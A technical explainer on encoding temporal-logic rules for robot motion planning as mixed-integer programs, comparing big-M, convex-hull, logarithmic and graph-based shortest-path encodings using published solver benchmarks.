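Only one lⱼ is 1, so only one q can be positive, and it takes its value from g at the loop start. The solver can now set f₆ to 1 only if the path visits A within the loop. Checking one lap is enough because every later lap is identical. For the robot on its charger, g₆ = 0, so f₆ = 0 and the rule fails.

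With both sets of variables, and the same for site B, the program has exactly one possible path:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| At A (aₜ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At B (bₜ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A by step 6 (gₜ) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eventually A (fₜ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solver sets l₃ = 1, so steps 3 to 6 repeat and the robot moves between the 1-metre and 3-metre marks for ever. At step 5 the robot has just left A, so g₅ = 0, but f₅ = 1 because it returns there on the next lap.

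### Counting the variables

The program has 20 binary variables, 14 for the sites (two sites, seven steps) and 6 loop selectors. The truth variables are continuous, as before. Each site has 26 of them, with 7 for "eventually", 6 for g, 6 for q and 7 for "always eventually". One more, for the "and" that joins the two halves, brings the total to 53. The positions and inputs add 13.

A patrol rule can be encoded with fewer variables. On a lasso, "always eventually A" is true if and only if the loop contains a visit to A, so the program can drop f and q and require gⱼ ≥ lⱼ for each j. Step 0 is never in the loop, so the program can also drop that step's two binary variables, leaving 18 binary variables and 12 continuous truth variables. The size of both versions grows in proportion to the number of steps.

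### From bounded model checking to robots

Like the STL translation, the encoding comes from bounded model checking. A model checker looks for a path that breaks a rule by searching for one that satisfies the rule's negation. A planner can run the same search on the rule itself to find a path that obeys it. In model checking, the engineer translates the search for a rule-breaking path of length k into a formula over true-or-false variables. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. If none exist, the engineer increases k and tries again. Even with shared subformulas, the size of the original 1999 encoding grew with the cube of k. The version with two sets of variables grows in proportion to k and was clearly faster in experiments by Biere and colleagues.

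Control engineers' first mixed-integer encodings of LTL had no loops. In *Optimal Control of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2008), Karaman, Sanfelice and Frazzoli assumed that every basic statement eventually stays true or stays false. A robot can then reach a goal and stay there, but it cannot patrol two separate sites forever, because "at A" has to keep switching between true and false. In their example, a robot moving in a plane, with motion that depends on its position, had to reach two regions and avoid a third. The solver found a plan in less than a second. Their encoding of "until" uses a separate variable for each pair of steps, or 1,891 variables for a plan of 60 steps, while the recursive encoding needs about 300.

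Wolff, Topcu and Murray introduced loops in *Optimization-based Trajectory Generation with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014), using big-M constraints to link the encoding of Biere and colleagues to continuous states. Their method covers all of LTL. In their main test, a vehicle had to avoid obstacles and either keep visiting A and B or keep visiting C and D. The plan had 25 steps of 0.35 seconds, and the programs averaged 570 binary variables and 4,800 constraints. The vehicles included a quadrotor model with 10 state variables and abstract vehicles with up to 20. They report that they could compute plans quickly on a laptop, and that preparing the problem in the modelling tool took longer than solving it.

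Wolff (2014), in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a doctoral thesis, gives exact times for a similar task with one pick-up point and two delivery points. The plans had 60 steps, and Wolff fixed in advance that the second half was the loop. This test used a leaner encoding for common rule patterns, with about 394 binary variables. Wolff ran each vehicle in 20 random environments with a limit of 45 seconds:

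| Vehicle | State variables | Average time to a valid plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator chain, order 2 | 4 | 1.1 s | 20 of 20 |
| Integrator chain, order 6 | 12 | 4.7 s | 20 of 20 |
| Integrator chain, order 10 | 20 | 9.4 s | 20 of 20 |
| Quadrotor | 10 | 4.2 s | 20 of 20 |
| Car, 3 linear pieces | 3 | 43.9 s | 4 of 20 |
| Car, 4 linear pieces | 3 | 42.4 s | 2 of 20 |

The number of state variables affected solving time much less than whether the dynamics were linear. The car steers, so its motion isn't linear, and the program must also choose which linear approximation applies at each step. These times are for finding the first valid plan, and proving that a plan is the best one can take far longer. When Wolff solved for the loop first and the approach to it afterwards, the car with three pieces succeeded in all 20 environments, in 10.7 seconds on average. This shortcut can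 fail in other cases because the vehicle may not be able to reach the chosen loop in time.

### When no lasso turns up

With five steps instead of six, the corridor program has no solution. A loop that touches both sites takes at least four steps, which leaves one step for the approach, and one step takes the robot only to the 4-metre mark. From there, going to A and back takes six steps, but only four remain. A solver would correctly report that the constraints are infeasible, but this rules out only five-step plans, and the patrol is possible with six.

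Adding steps never makes a feasible problem infeasible, because any lasso can be made one step longer by moving the first step of its loop into the start and beginning the loop one step later. An engineer can therefore begin with a generous length, though this makes the program bigger. In a finite system, some length is always enough, but it can be very large. Biere and colleagues give the example of a binary counter, which needs exponentially many steps in its number of bits before it repeats a state. They add a check that can show when the search can stop, although older methods remained better at proving complex properties. Wolff and colleagues left to later work the question of when a sufficient length can be calculated for continuous systems.

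A continuous system may have valid behaviour but no lasso of any length. For example, a point that moves around a circle by exactly one radian per step, with no input, visits the left and right halves infinitely often, so it satisfies the patrol rule. It never returns exactly to an earlier position, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. After 710 steps it is within 0.00006 radians of its start, but the loop constraint still fails. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that their method is conservative for this reason. The example is extreme because nothing steers the point. A vehicle with some room to manoeuvre can usually return exactly to an earlier state by using a little more time or energy.

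Solvers meet the loop constraint only up to a tolerance, so the end of a loop may not exactly match its start. If a loop lasts 10 seconds and ends with a velocity 0.000001 metres per second higher than it began, a robot that replays the inputs without correction adds that velocity error again on each lap. After about 450 laps, or 75 minutes, it is a metre off course. Wolff and colleagues compute fixed inputs and leave disturbances to later work, so a real robot also needs feedback, such as re-solving the problem at every step.

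Even in a finite system, it can be hard to find the shortest lasso. Finding the shortest patrol loop through many sites, for example, is a form of the travelling salesman problem. Rahmani and O'Kane prove that in their setting, with several rules of different priority, finding the shortest of the best lassos is NP-hard, and so is finding one within any constant factor of that length. They compared a greedy method with an exhaustive search on random graphs with 500 states. The greedy method took about 0.1 milliseconds, but its lassos were 2.35 times as long on average. The exhaustive search finished within 20 minutes on only 62 of 100 graphs, and took more than 8 minutes on average when it did. An engineer who tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the solver succeeds is also looking for a shortest lasso, and so faces the same difficulty.

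### Building the automaton first

The older approach starts with the formula instead of the plan. A program builds the formula's Büchi automaton, combines it with a finite graph of the robot's possible moves, and searches the combined graph for a loop that passes through a marked state.

If the robot in the corridor can stand only on whole-metre marks, it has six possible positions. The automaton needs three states: "waiting for A", "waiting for B" and "round complete", which is the marked state. The combined graph has 18 nodes, and the search finds the same loop between the 1-metre and 3-metre marks without any choice of k. If the graph had no such loop, the robot could not patrol from those marks with a plan of any length. The mixed-integer program's failure at one value of k would not prove this.

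Building the graphs is the difficult part. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and each extra rule multiplies the size of the combined graph. In one example by Rahmani and O'Kane, a robot entertains the residents of a retirement home under one strict rule and six optional ones. Planning took 22 seconds, much of it to build a combined graph of 1,440 nodes. When the priorities changed, they reused the graph and found a new lasso in 0.02 seconds.

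For a robot with continuous states, the older method must also divide the state space into finitely many cells and work out which moves between cells are possible. Wolff timed one such tool at 22 seconds for a system with two state variables, while the mixed-integer method usually solves problems of that size in seconds. According to the thesis, the division is typically feasible only below six continuous dimensions, which rules out the quadrotor. However, the older method's finite graph can yield a rule for what to do in every cell, so the robot can continue if something pushes it off its path. The mixed-integer program returns only a single path.

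If the environment is already a graph, it does not need to be divided. *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Smith, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) plans for a robot that gathers data on a road network and must keep returning to places where it can upload. The method uses the automaton to find a path that minimises the longest time between uploads. For robots with continuous motion, *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Kurtz and Lin, 2023) combines an automaton with convex optimisation.

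## Why do some encodings of the same rule solve much faster than others?

Exact encodings of a rule allow the same plans and have the same optimum, but their solving times can differ by a factor of several hundred. Branch and bound's running time is roughly the number of branches it examines times the time it takes to solve each relaxation. A tighter relaxation, whose optimum is closer to the true one, can reduce the number of branches because the solver discards bad ones earlier. Using fewer binary variables also helps, because it leaves fewer cases to examine. These two aims often conflict, since tight encodings tend to need more variables, which make each relaxation slower to solve, and very compact encodings can leave the solver less structure to exploit.

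### The tank's relaxation

The small tank from the STL translation starts empty, gains at most 1 metre per step and must reach 2 metres at some step from 1 to 3. The objective is to minimise the total amount pumped, which equals the final level, and the true optimum is 2. The binary variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ mark the steps at which the level meets the target, and at least one must be 1.

The relaxation can set the binary variable for each step to one third, which weakens the target constraint at that step to x(t) ≥ 2 − 2M/3. Kurtz and Lin (2021), in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, measure the looseness of an encoding by its relaxation gap, the difference between the true optimum and the relaxation's optimum, divided by the true optimum.

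| Encoding of the tank rule | Lowest cost in the relaxation | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|
| big-M with M = 10 | 0 | 100% |
| big-M with M = 2 | 2/3 | 67% |
| convex hull of all valid plans | 2 | 0% |

With M = 10, the relaxation leaves the pump off and gives a bound of 0, which was already obvious. Any M of 3 or more gives the same bound. With M = 2 the bound is 2/3, which helps when the tank is part of a larger program, because the solver can discard a branch once the other parts cost within 2/3 of the best plan found so far. With the convex hull, the first relaxation costs 2, so a solver that has also found a plan of cost 2 can stop without branching.

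Longer time windows weaken the big-M bound. If the level must reach 2 metres in at least one of 30 steps, each binary variable can be 1/30 in the relaxation, which then requires pumping only 2/30 of a metre, even with M = 2. The true optimum is still 2 metres.

### Finding the smallest valid M

The smallest valid M is the predicate's largest possible violation, which an engineer can compute before planning starts, as *Learning Mixed-Integer Convex Optimization Strategies for Robot Planning and Control* (2020) notes. For a linear predicate, the calculation takes one line, with each variable set to the end of its range that makes its term smallest. Suppose a robot in a room 15 metres square must satisfy x − 2y + 3 ≥ 0. The left side is smallest at x = 0 and y = 15, where it equals −27, so M = 27.

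Every predicate at every step can have its own M. In the tank, the level at step 1 cannot exceed 1 metre, so it cannot break the 2.5-metre limit and that constraint needs no M. The model's equations can also reduce M in the target constraints. With M = 2 everywhere, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 2/3 on the final level and, if the solver minimises x(2) instead, 1/3 on the level at step 2. Every valid plan also satisfies these bounds, so the target can be missed by at most 4/3 at step 3 and 5/3 at step 2. Using these as the new values of M raises the relaxation's optimum from 0.67 to 0.92. Repeating the procedure raises it to about 1.38, but no further.

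When exactly one of several regions must hold, M can depend on which other region applies. Suppose a program divides a 5-metre corridor into the parts from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 5 metres, with binary variables δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The constraint for the first part is x ≤ 1. In the second part, x exceeds this by at most 1 metre, and in the third by at most 4, so the constraint becomes

x ≤ 1 + δ₂ + 4δ₃.

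A single M would have to be 4 for both. *Towards Tighter Convex Relaxation of Mixed-Integer Programs* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which maximises each violation over each of the other regions.

### The convex hull formulation

The best possible relaxation of an "or" is the smallest convex set that contains all its alternatives. The standard way to write this set uses disaggregated variables, which means that the program splits each variable into one copy per alternative. For two bounded regions, A₁x ≤ b₁ and A₂x ≤ b₂, the constraints are

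- x = x₁ + x₂
- A₁x₁ ≤ b₁λ₁ and A₂x₂ ≤ b₂λ₂
- λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, with λ₁ and λ₂ equal to 0 or 1.

This encoding does not use M. If λ₁ = 1, then λ₂ = 0 and the second set of constraints becomes A₂x₂ ≤ 0. If the second region is bounded, this forces x₂ = 0, so x equals x₁ and lies in the first region. The relaxation also allows λ₁ = λ₂ = ½, which makes x the midpoint of a point in the first region and a point in the second.

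For the tank, the program splits the whole plan into three partial plans, one for each step at which the level might reach the target. Partial plan i has levels xᵢ(t) and inputs uᵢ(t), and the sums of the three give the real levels and inputs. The constraints on each partial plan are

- xᵢ(0) = 0 and xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)
- 0 ≤ uᵢ(t) ≤ aᵢ and 0 ≤ xᵢ(t) ≤ 2.5aᵢ
- xᵢ(i) ≥ 2aᵢ

and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1. The level in a partial plan never falls, so it ends at 2aᵢ or higher. Adding the three final levels gives x(3) ≥ 2, even when the aᵢ are fractions. The relaxation is exact because each partial plan obeys the tank's equations as well as the target.

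Applying the same method to the "or" alone, without the tank's equations, doesn't improve the bound. With levels between 0 and 3, the convex hull of "x(1) ≥ 2 or x(2) ≥ 2 or x(3) ≥ 2" is the set where x(1) + x(2) + x(3) ≥ 2. The big-M constraints with M = 2 have exactly this relaxation, so the bound is again 2/3. *On disjunction convex hulls by lifting* (2024) proves that the best possible big-M constraints describe the convex hull in several cases, including one that covers boxes, and gives examples where they don't. For the many STL targets that are boxes, a well-chosen M already gives the best relaxation of each "or", and the remaining gap comes from how the "or" interacts with the motion and the other rules.

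Writing the hull requires extra variables. The tank has three levels and three inputs, so three partial plans add 18 continuous variables. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Loopless Flux Distributions in Metabolic Networks* (2025) uses the same formulation for two-way choices and adds two continuous variables for each original one. A robot with four state variables and two inputs has about 300 variables over 50 steps, so an "eventually" over those steps adds about 15,000. With a second such rule, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations of arrival times, and the hull of all valid plans would need about 750,000 variables. Each further rule multiplies this number by 50. Engineers therefore usually write the hull of one part of the problem at a time, which leaves some gap.

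Even a partial hull can be too big. *Between steps* (2021) repeats a folklore observation that convex hull formulations with extra variables perform worse than expected, and explains that big-M can be faster because its subproblems are simpler. *Strong Formulations for Hybrid System Control* (2024) reports the same difficulty with large control problems. In *P-split formulations* (2022), Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay developed a compromise for constraints that are sums of many terms. It groups the terms into P parts and copies only the total of each part instead of every variable. On many of their 320 test problems, the solver examined about as many branches as with the convex hull, in about a tenth of the time.

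### A tighter relaxation without copies

Sometimes one can tighten an encoding without adding any variables. Suppose the level must stay at 2 metres or more for two consecutive steps, somewhere between steps 1 and 4. The possible pairs are steps 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, with variables c₁, c₂ and c₃ that add up to 1. The standard encoding links each pair to its own two steps:

c₁ ≤ a₁, c₁ ≤ a₂, c₂ ≤ a₂, c₂ ≤ a₃, c₃ ≤ a₃, c₃ ≤ a₄.

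The relaxation sets all seven variables to one third. But only one pair can be the chosen one, and both c₁ and c₂ need step 2, so a₂ must be at least their sum:

c₁ ≤ a₁, c₁ + c₂ ≤ a₂, c₂ + c₃ ≤ a₃, c₃ ≤ a₄.

These four constraints imply the other six. They force a₂ and a₃ to be at least two thirds when each c is one third, and the a's always add up to at least 2, as they do in any real plan. Lin and colleagues derive such constraints for general formulas by starting from a flow-based encoding with many copied variables and eliminating the copies algebraically, which doesn't loosen the relaxation.

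Their experiments separate the effect of tightness from the effect of size. In one set, three robots on a road network had to serve nine locations within 50 steps. All the encodings had 245 binary variables. The times are medians over 50 random problems, for the solver Gurobi to find the best plan and prove it optimal:

| Encoding | Continuous variables | Relaxation gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
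| standard | 17,656 | 31.2% | 52.9 s |
| tight, with copied variables | 242,800 | 6.7% | 1,202.6 s |
| tight, copies eliminated | 17,645 | 6.7% | 1.7 s |

The tight encoding with copies has a much better relaxation than the standard encoding, but it is 23 times slower because each relaxation is so large. An equally tight encoding without the copies is 31 times faster than the standard one. With CPLEX, another commercial solver, it was 344 times faster, taking 13 seconds instead of 4,476.

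### Fewer binary variables

The other approach reduces the number of binary variables without changing the relaxation. An "or" only needs to record which alternative the plan uses, so six binary variables are enough for 64 alternatives. Juan Pablo Vielma and George Nemhauser expressed this idea as linear constraints in 2011, and Kurtz and Lin applied it to STL in 2022.

The constraints apply to a group of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, only one of which may be non-zero. For an "or" with variable z and part variables z₁ to z_N, the group is 1 − z, z₁, …, z_N. If z = 0, the first entry is 1 and the "or" enforces nothing. If z = 1, exactly one part variable is 1. The parts whose variables are 0 may still hold, as in any one-sided encoding.

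In the tank, the group is 1 − e, a₁, a₂, a₃, where e stands for "eventually". Number the four entries from 0 to 3 and write the numbers in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two binary variables, ζ₁ and ζ₂, stand for the two digits:

- a₂ + a₃ ≤ ζ₁ (entries whose first digit is 1)
- (1 − e) + a₁ ≤ 1 − ζ₁ (entries whose first digit is 0)
- a₁ + a₃ ≤ ζ₂ (entries whose second digit is 1)
- (1 − e) + a₂ ≤ 1 − ζ₂ (entries whose second digit is 0).

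With ζ₁ = 1 and ζ₂ = 0, the middle two constraints force 1 − e, a₁ and a₃ to zero, so a₂ must be 1. The a's can be continuous, so the tank needs two binary variables instead of three. In general, an "or" with N parts needs log₂(N + 1) binary variables, rounded up. *A mixed-integer branching approach for very small formulations of disjunctive constraints* (2017) shows that traditional formulations of a broad class of such choices need at least a logarithmic number of binary variables.

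The new encoding saves more binary variables as the window gets longer. For "always a and eventually b" over 50 steps, the standard encoding uses 100 binary variables, one for each predicate at each step. The new encoding needs only six, because "always a" needs none, and the 50 alternatives of "eventually b", plus the entry 1 − z, make a group of 51 that six binary digits can distinguish.

Kurtz and Lin describe the change from 100 binary variables to six as a reduction from exponential to linear complexity, since 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations and six have 64. That overstates the gain for a single "or". Once a solver fixes one alternative at 1 in a one-sided encoding, it doesn't need to branch on the others, so it checks about 50 cases rather than 2¹⁰⁰.

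The logarithmic encoding doesn't tighten the relaxation either. Whatever fractions the solver gives the a's, it can choose ζ₁ and ζ₂ to match, so the tank's bound with M = 2 is still 2/3. But the encoding changes the effect of each branching decision. With a 63-step window, the tank's relaxation gives a bound of 2/63. Fixing one of the original binary variables at 0 excludes one time step and raises the bound to 2/62, whereas fixing the first digit excludes about half the window and roughly doubles the bound on both branches.

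### Flattening

The number of binary variables in this encoding depends on how the engineer writes the formula. "a or b or c" is one "or" with three parts, so its group has four entries and needs two binary variables. The equivalent "a or (b or c)" has two "ors" with two parts each. Each "or" has a group of three entries and needs two binary variables, so the whole formula needs four.

Kurtz and Lin store a formula as a tree. Wherever an "or" sits directly under another "or", or an "and" directly under another "and", they move the lower node's parts up one level and delete the node. This also merges temporal operators, since "eventually" is an "or" over time steps. For example, "eventually, over 46 steps, at target 1 or target 2" becomes one "or" with 92 parts, which takes 7 binary variables.

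Flattening always reduced the number of binary variables in their tests, but not always the solving time. They suspect that some of the solver's heuristics work better on unflattened formulas, and they flattened only where it helped.

### Kurtz and Lin's comparison

The logarithmic encoding was tested on a robot moving in a 15-by-15-metre square, using Gurobi on a laptop. In the two-target task, the robot avoids an obstacle, stays at one of two targets for a while and reaches a goal. The narrow-passage task has four obstacles and two possible goals. In the many-target task, the robot visits one target from each of five pairs, and in the door puzzle it must collect keys before passing through doors.

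| Task | Steps | Binary variables, standard | Binary variables, logarithmic | Time, standard | Time, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-target | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 s | 0.58 s |
| Two-target | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 s | 13.3 s |
| Narrow passage | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.27 s | 5.92 s |
| Narrow passage | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 168.8 s | 158.1 s |
| Many-target | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.36 s | 16.8 s |
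| Many-target | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 s | 2,666 s |
| Door puzzle | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.46 s | 8.75 s |
| Door puzzle | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 s | 1,392 s |

The logarithmic encoding is faster in every comparison at 50 steps, by a factor of 56 on the two-target task but only barely in the narrow passage. At 25 steps it is faster in only one comparison, and only slightly. On the many-target task at 25 steps, it takes five times as long as the standard encoding, even though it has less than half as many binary variables. The table gives a single time for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the times vary with factors such as the starting position.

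One can reconstruct the binary variable counts for the two-target task from its formula. In the logarithmic encoding, the obstacle uses 153 of the 166 variables, because it is a four-way "or" at each of 51 steps and each "or" needs three. The goal uses 6, and the choice of target and arrival time uses 7. In the standard encoding, the obstacle and the goal use 204 each, and the two targets use the other 2,208. The targets use so many because possible stays overlap, such as those starting at steps 10 and 11, and the program apparently created new variables for the shared steps each time. With one variable for each predicate and step, the standard encoding would need 816 in total. Some of the improvement from 749 seconds to 13.3 may therefore come from removing duplicate variables rather than from the logarithm.

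By the same kind of count, a fully flattened many-target task at 50 steps would need only 188 binary variables, but the table lists 846. Kurtz and Lin flattened formulas only when doing so made solving faster, so the version with more than four times as many binary variables probably solved faster.

Presolve may explain why compact encodings can be slower than the standard one. Before it starts branching, Gurobi simplifies the program by removing redundant constraints, fixing variables and tightening coefficients, including values of M. On the 25-step narrow-passage task, with presolve on, the standard encoding solved in 2.27 seconds and the logarithmic one in 5.92 seconds. With presolve off, the standard encoding took over an hour and the logarithmic one about a minute. Kurtz and Lin suggest that presolve uses the standard encoding's extra binary variables to make further simplifications.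 If so, the number of binary variables in an encoding is a poor guide to the size of the program that the solver searches.

A year earlier, they had pursued the opposite aim. Their 2021 encoding for a robot on a grid has one binary variable for each possible move, where the standard encoding has one for each position. It uses many more binary variables to get a tighter relaxation. On a task with six types of waypoint, the solving time fell from 85 minutes to 26 seconds.

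### Later comparisons

Lin and colleagues also tested robots with continuous motion and found a weaker relationship between tightness and speed. For a point-like robot that had to visit targets in a prescribed order, their tight encoding reduced the relaxation gap only from 41.0% to 36.5%, yet the median time to prove the optimum fell from 142 to 48 seconds. The tight encoding also had less than half as many constraints, which may explain part of the speedup. For a model of a two-legged walking robot, the gap fell further, from 34.8% to 14.4%, but the median time rose from 116 to 164 seconds. In 50 trials with the walking robot, the tight encoding was clearly faster in 23 and the standard one in 20. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the robot's dynamics, which need their own binary variables for turning angles and footholds and take up most of the solving time.

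A tight relaxation also does not by itself produce good plans. *Scalable Inspection Planning via Flow-based Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) studies robots that must inspect a set of points, without temporal logic. The formulation with the tightest relaxation consistently gave the best lower bounds, but more compact ones tended to find better plans in the same time because Gurobi could apply more of its general-purpose search heuristics to them. An operator who needs a good plan quickly may therefore prefer a different encoding from one who needs a proof of optimality.

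Other recent work tries to improve tightness and size together. Thompson, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes*, divide the robot's map into convex regions and use one binary variable for each region at each step. These variables replace the big-M constraints for each side of a target or obstacle, and the temporal rule becomes linear inequalities on the region variables. They report that this encoding often needs about a tenth as many binary variables as earlier ones and performed better on a door-and-key puzzle.

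In time window temporal logic, a related language for sequences of tasks with deadlines, the bottleneck is instead joining one task to the next. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) encodes holding a condition without binary variables, but joining two tasks takes two binary variables for each step at which the first might end and the second begin. For k tasks over T steps, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to kT, which a logarithmic encoding could reduce to k log T.

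### Choosing an encoding

An engineer can try both of Kurtz and Lin's encodings with stlpy, their free Python library, which builds STL formulas, evaluates them on signals and generates the mixed-integer programs. Switching encodings means changing the name of the solver class. The library's mixed-integer solvers accept only linear systems and linear predicates, and in practice they need a commercial solver such as Gurobi or Mosek, because the free alternative tends to be very slow. The documentation page *Solving Control Problems* recommends the standard encoding for short horizons and the logarithmic one for long horizons, which agrees with the published table. Other papers also use stlpy, including *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2025), which encodes its planning problems with it.

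The library's default M of 1,000 is worth changing first. In a room 15 metres across, no position can violate a limit by more than 15 metres, so an M of 30 is enough even with the robustness margin. Presolve may reduce an oversized M, but an engineer can't count on it. With M = 1,000, Gurobi's default tolerance also lets a plan that misses a target by a centimetre pass as valid.

After that, the solver's log is usually enough to decide what to change. If the objective value of the first relaxation is far below that of the best plan, a tighter encoding may help. Separate values of M for each step and summed constraints like those for the two-step stay are good places to start, since neither adds variables. If the two values are close but the solver examines only a few branches per second, the program is probably too large, and copied variables are the first thing to remove. The logarithmic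 encoding suits long "eventually" windows. If most of the binary variables describe the robot's motion instead of the rule, as in the walking robot, re-encoding the rule is unlikely to help much.

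## Can a temporal task be solved as a shortest-path problem?

Unlike most mixed-integer programs, the shortest-path problem has no relaxation gap, so a solver can find the best route through a road network without branching. Several research groups have therefore tried to write temporal tasks as shortest-path problems. On some tasks, their planners take seconds, while the standard encoding takes more than an hour.

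### Why a shortest path needs no branching

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and each edge has a length. A linear program can find the shortest route by modeling one unit of flow from the start to the goal. Each edge has a variable between 0 and 1 for the amount of flow on it. At every node except the start and goal, the flow in equals the flow out. The program minimizes the sum of length times flow over all edges.

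Suppose two routes lead to the goal, at costs of 2 and 5. Sending half the flow along each costs the average, 3.5. Every fractional flow is a mixture of whole routes, perhaps with some loops, and loops can't lower the cost if no edge has a negative cost. An average is never lower than its smallest member, so at least one optimal solution is a single whole route.

A temporal rule can spoil this. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, with a key room on one side and a doorway on the other. The goal lies behind the doorway. A move between neighbouring places costs 1 and takes one step, and waiting is free. The rule is

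(not doorway) until key, and eventually goal.

The shortest valid plan is hall, key room, hall, doorway, goal, which takes 4 moves. Without the key rule, the robot would go straight to the goal in 2 moves.

To add time to the graph, a program copies each place for every step and draws an edge wherever the robot can get from one copy to the next. Suppose the robot must visit the key room before the doorway and be at the goal at step 5. The relaxation can break this rule even if the program requires the flow through the key room, added up over all steps before any flow enters the doorway, to be at least 1. That constraint applies to the total flow, not to each route, so some of the flow can skip the key room. For example, half the flow can go to the key room, stay there for two steps and then go to the goal, while the other half waits in the hall and then goes straight through the doorway.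 The key room receives ½ + ½ = 1, so the constraint holds, and the objective value is 3 instead of 4. If the deadline is step 10, one seventh of the flow can wait in the key room for seven steps, and the objective value falls to about 2.3.

### A flow over time, with the rule added on top

The 2021 encoding by Kurtz and Lin has this structure, with one binary variable per move. It covers metric temporal logic (LTL with time bounds on the operators) for a robot with a finite list of positions and moves. Flow constraints link the moves into a path, and the truth variables for the formula are the same as in the standard encoding.

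The standard encoding uses variables for positions and requires a robot at one position to be at a neighbouring position a step later. In the relaxation, which allows fractional values, this lets parts of the robot jump across the map. Suppose half the robot is at A and half at B, and C is next to both. Half a robot at C satisfies the requirements for both A and B, so the other half can appear anywhere. Using flow variables on edges prevents this, because whatever leaves a position must follow an edge to a neighbour.

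Kurtz and Lin tested the encoding on a robot that had to reach a goal within 15 steps and avoid an obstacle. The standard encoding had 1,600 binary variables, which matches a grid of 100 cells at 16 steps. The new one had 11,760, for 784 possible moves at each of 15 steps, but solving time fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.47. When the robot also had to visit one of two targets, solving time fell from 25.9 seconds to 0.61. The relaxation gap fell only from 99.99% to 94% in the first task and from 99.96% to 87% in the second, so even a modest improvement in the bound helped the solver a great deal.

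The gap is zero when a rule sets an exact step for each visit, such as "be at A or B at step 12 and never touch an obstacle". Such a rule only deletes nodes from the graph, which leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem. With a time window, parts of the flow can wait at the target, as in the key room. This probably explains much of the 94% gap, since the task had a window of 15 steps. Kurtz and Lin point out that this task could be written as an ordinary shortest-path problem.

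The graph's size is proportional to the number of positions times the number of steps. The formula adds truth variables and constraints but doesn't change the graph's size. The solver branches on the binary variables instead of rounding them, so the method stays sound, complete and optimal.

### Putting the rule into the graph

The program can stop parts of the flow from ignoring the key by making "has the key" part of the robot's position. An automaton for the formula tracks this, and for the key task it needs four states: "no key yet", "has the key", "finished" and "failed". The robot fails if it enters the doorway without the key. If the robot could reach the goal without passing the doorway, the automaton would need another state for "goal reached, key still missing".

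The program pairs each of the four places with each of the four states, which gives 16 nodes. It then removes those that the robot cannot reach or that mean failure, and five remain:

| Node | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| hall, no key yet | key room |
| key room, has the key | hall |
| hall, has the key | key room, doorway |
| doorway, has the key | hall, goal |
| goal, finished | none |

The graph has two copies of the hall, and only the second has an edge to the doorway. The shortest path is hall, key room, hall, doorway, goal, with a length of 4. All flow must pass through the key room because the graph has no other way to the doorway. The relaxation's optimal value is therefore also 4, whatever the deadline, and the program needs neither binary variables nor copies for each step. Staff-rostering models similarly send a flow through an automaton of shift rules.

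### Rooms instead of points

The length of a robot's path depends on where in each room it goes. Tobia Marcucci, Russ Tedrake and colleagues introduced a framework called a graph of convex sets in 2021. Each node is a convex region, and the planner chooses both a route through the graph and a point in each region along it. The cost of each edge depends on the chosen points.

In 2023, Kurtz and Lin combined this framework with automata for LTL. Their method has four steps:

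1. Divide the free space into convex regions and label each one, for example "key" or "doorway".
2. Convert the formula into an automaton.
3. Pair every region with every automaton state, and draw an edge where the regions touch and the automaton allows the change of state.
4. Find the shortest path in this graph.

Within each node, the robot follows a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. The curve never leaves the convex hull of its control points, so if they all lie in a convex region, the whole curve does. Further constraints make each curve start where the previous one ends, and with the same velocity if the path must be smooth. A path through the graph therefore obeys the formula at every moment, including between time steps.

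Choosing points as well as a route makes the problem NP-hard, so the relaxation is no longer always exact. Like the convex hull formulation, it has a flow on each edge and copies of the points scaled by that flow. Suppose half the flow enters a room at its left end and half at its right end. Both halves can leave from the middle, which is the average of the entry points, although no robot can do this. The relaxation's optimal value is still often close to the true one. Kurtz and Lin solve the relaxation, treat its fractional flows as probabilities and draw a path at random, backtracking from dead ends. They then fix that path and solve a convex problem for the best curve along it.

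Any path found by rounding still satisfies the formula, because every route to the target node does. Completeness is weaker, though. A full mixed-integer solve finds a path if one exists within the chosen regions and type of curve, while rounding finds one with probability 1 as the number of draws goes to infinity, provided the relaxation puts some flow on a feasible route. Rounding also doesn't guarantee optimality, but if the rounded path has the same objective value as the relaxation, it is provably optimal. In all the reported examples, fewer than ten draws were enough to find a satisfying path.

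| Task | Building the automaton | Building the graph | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| two keys and two doors | 0.54 s | 0.34 s | 0.29 s |
| five keys and five doors | 32 min | 547 s | 5.8 s |
| robot arm with 7 joints | 0.10 s | 0.08 s | 1.1 s |
| humanoid with 30 joints | 0.11 s | 0.18 s | 7.7 s |

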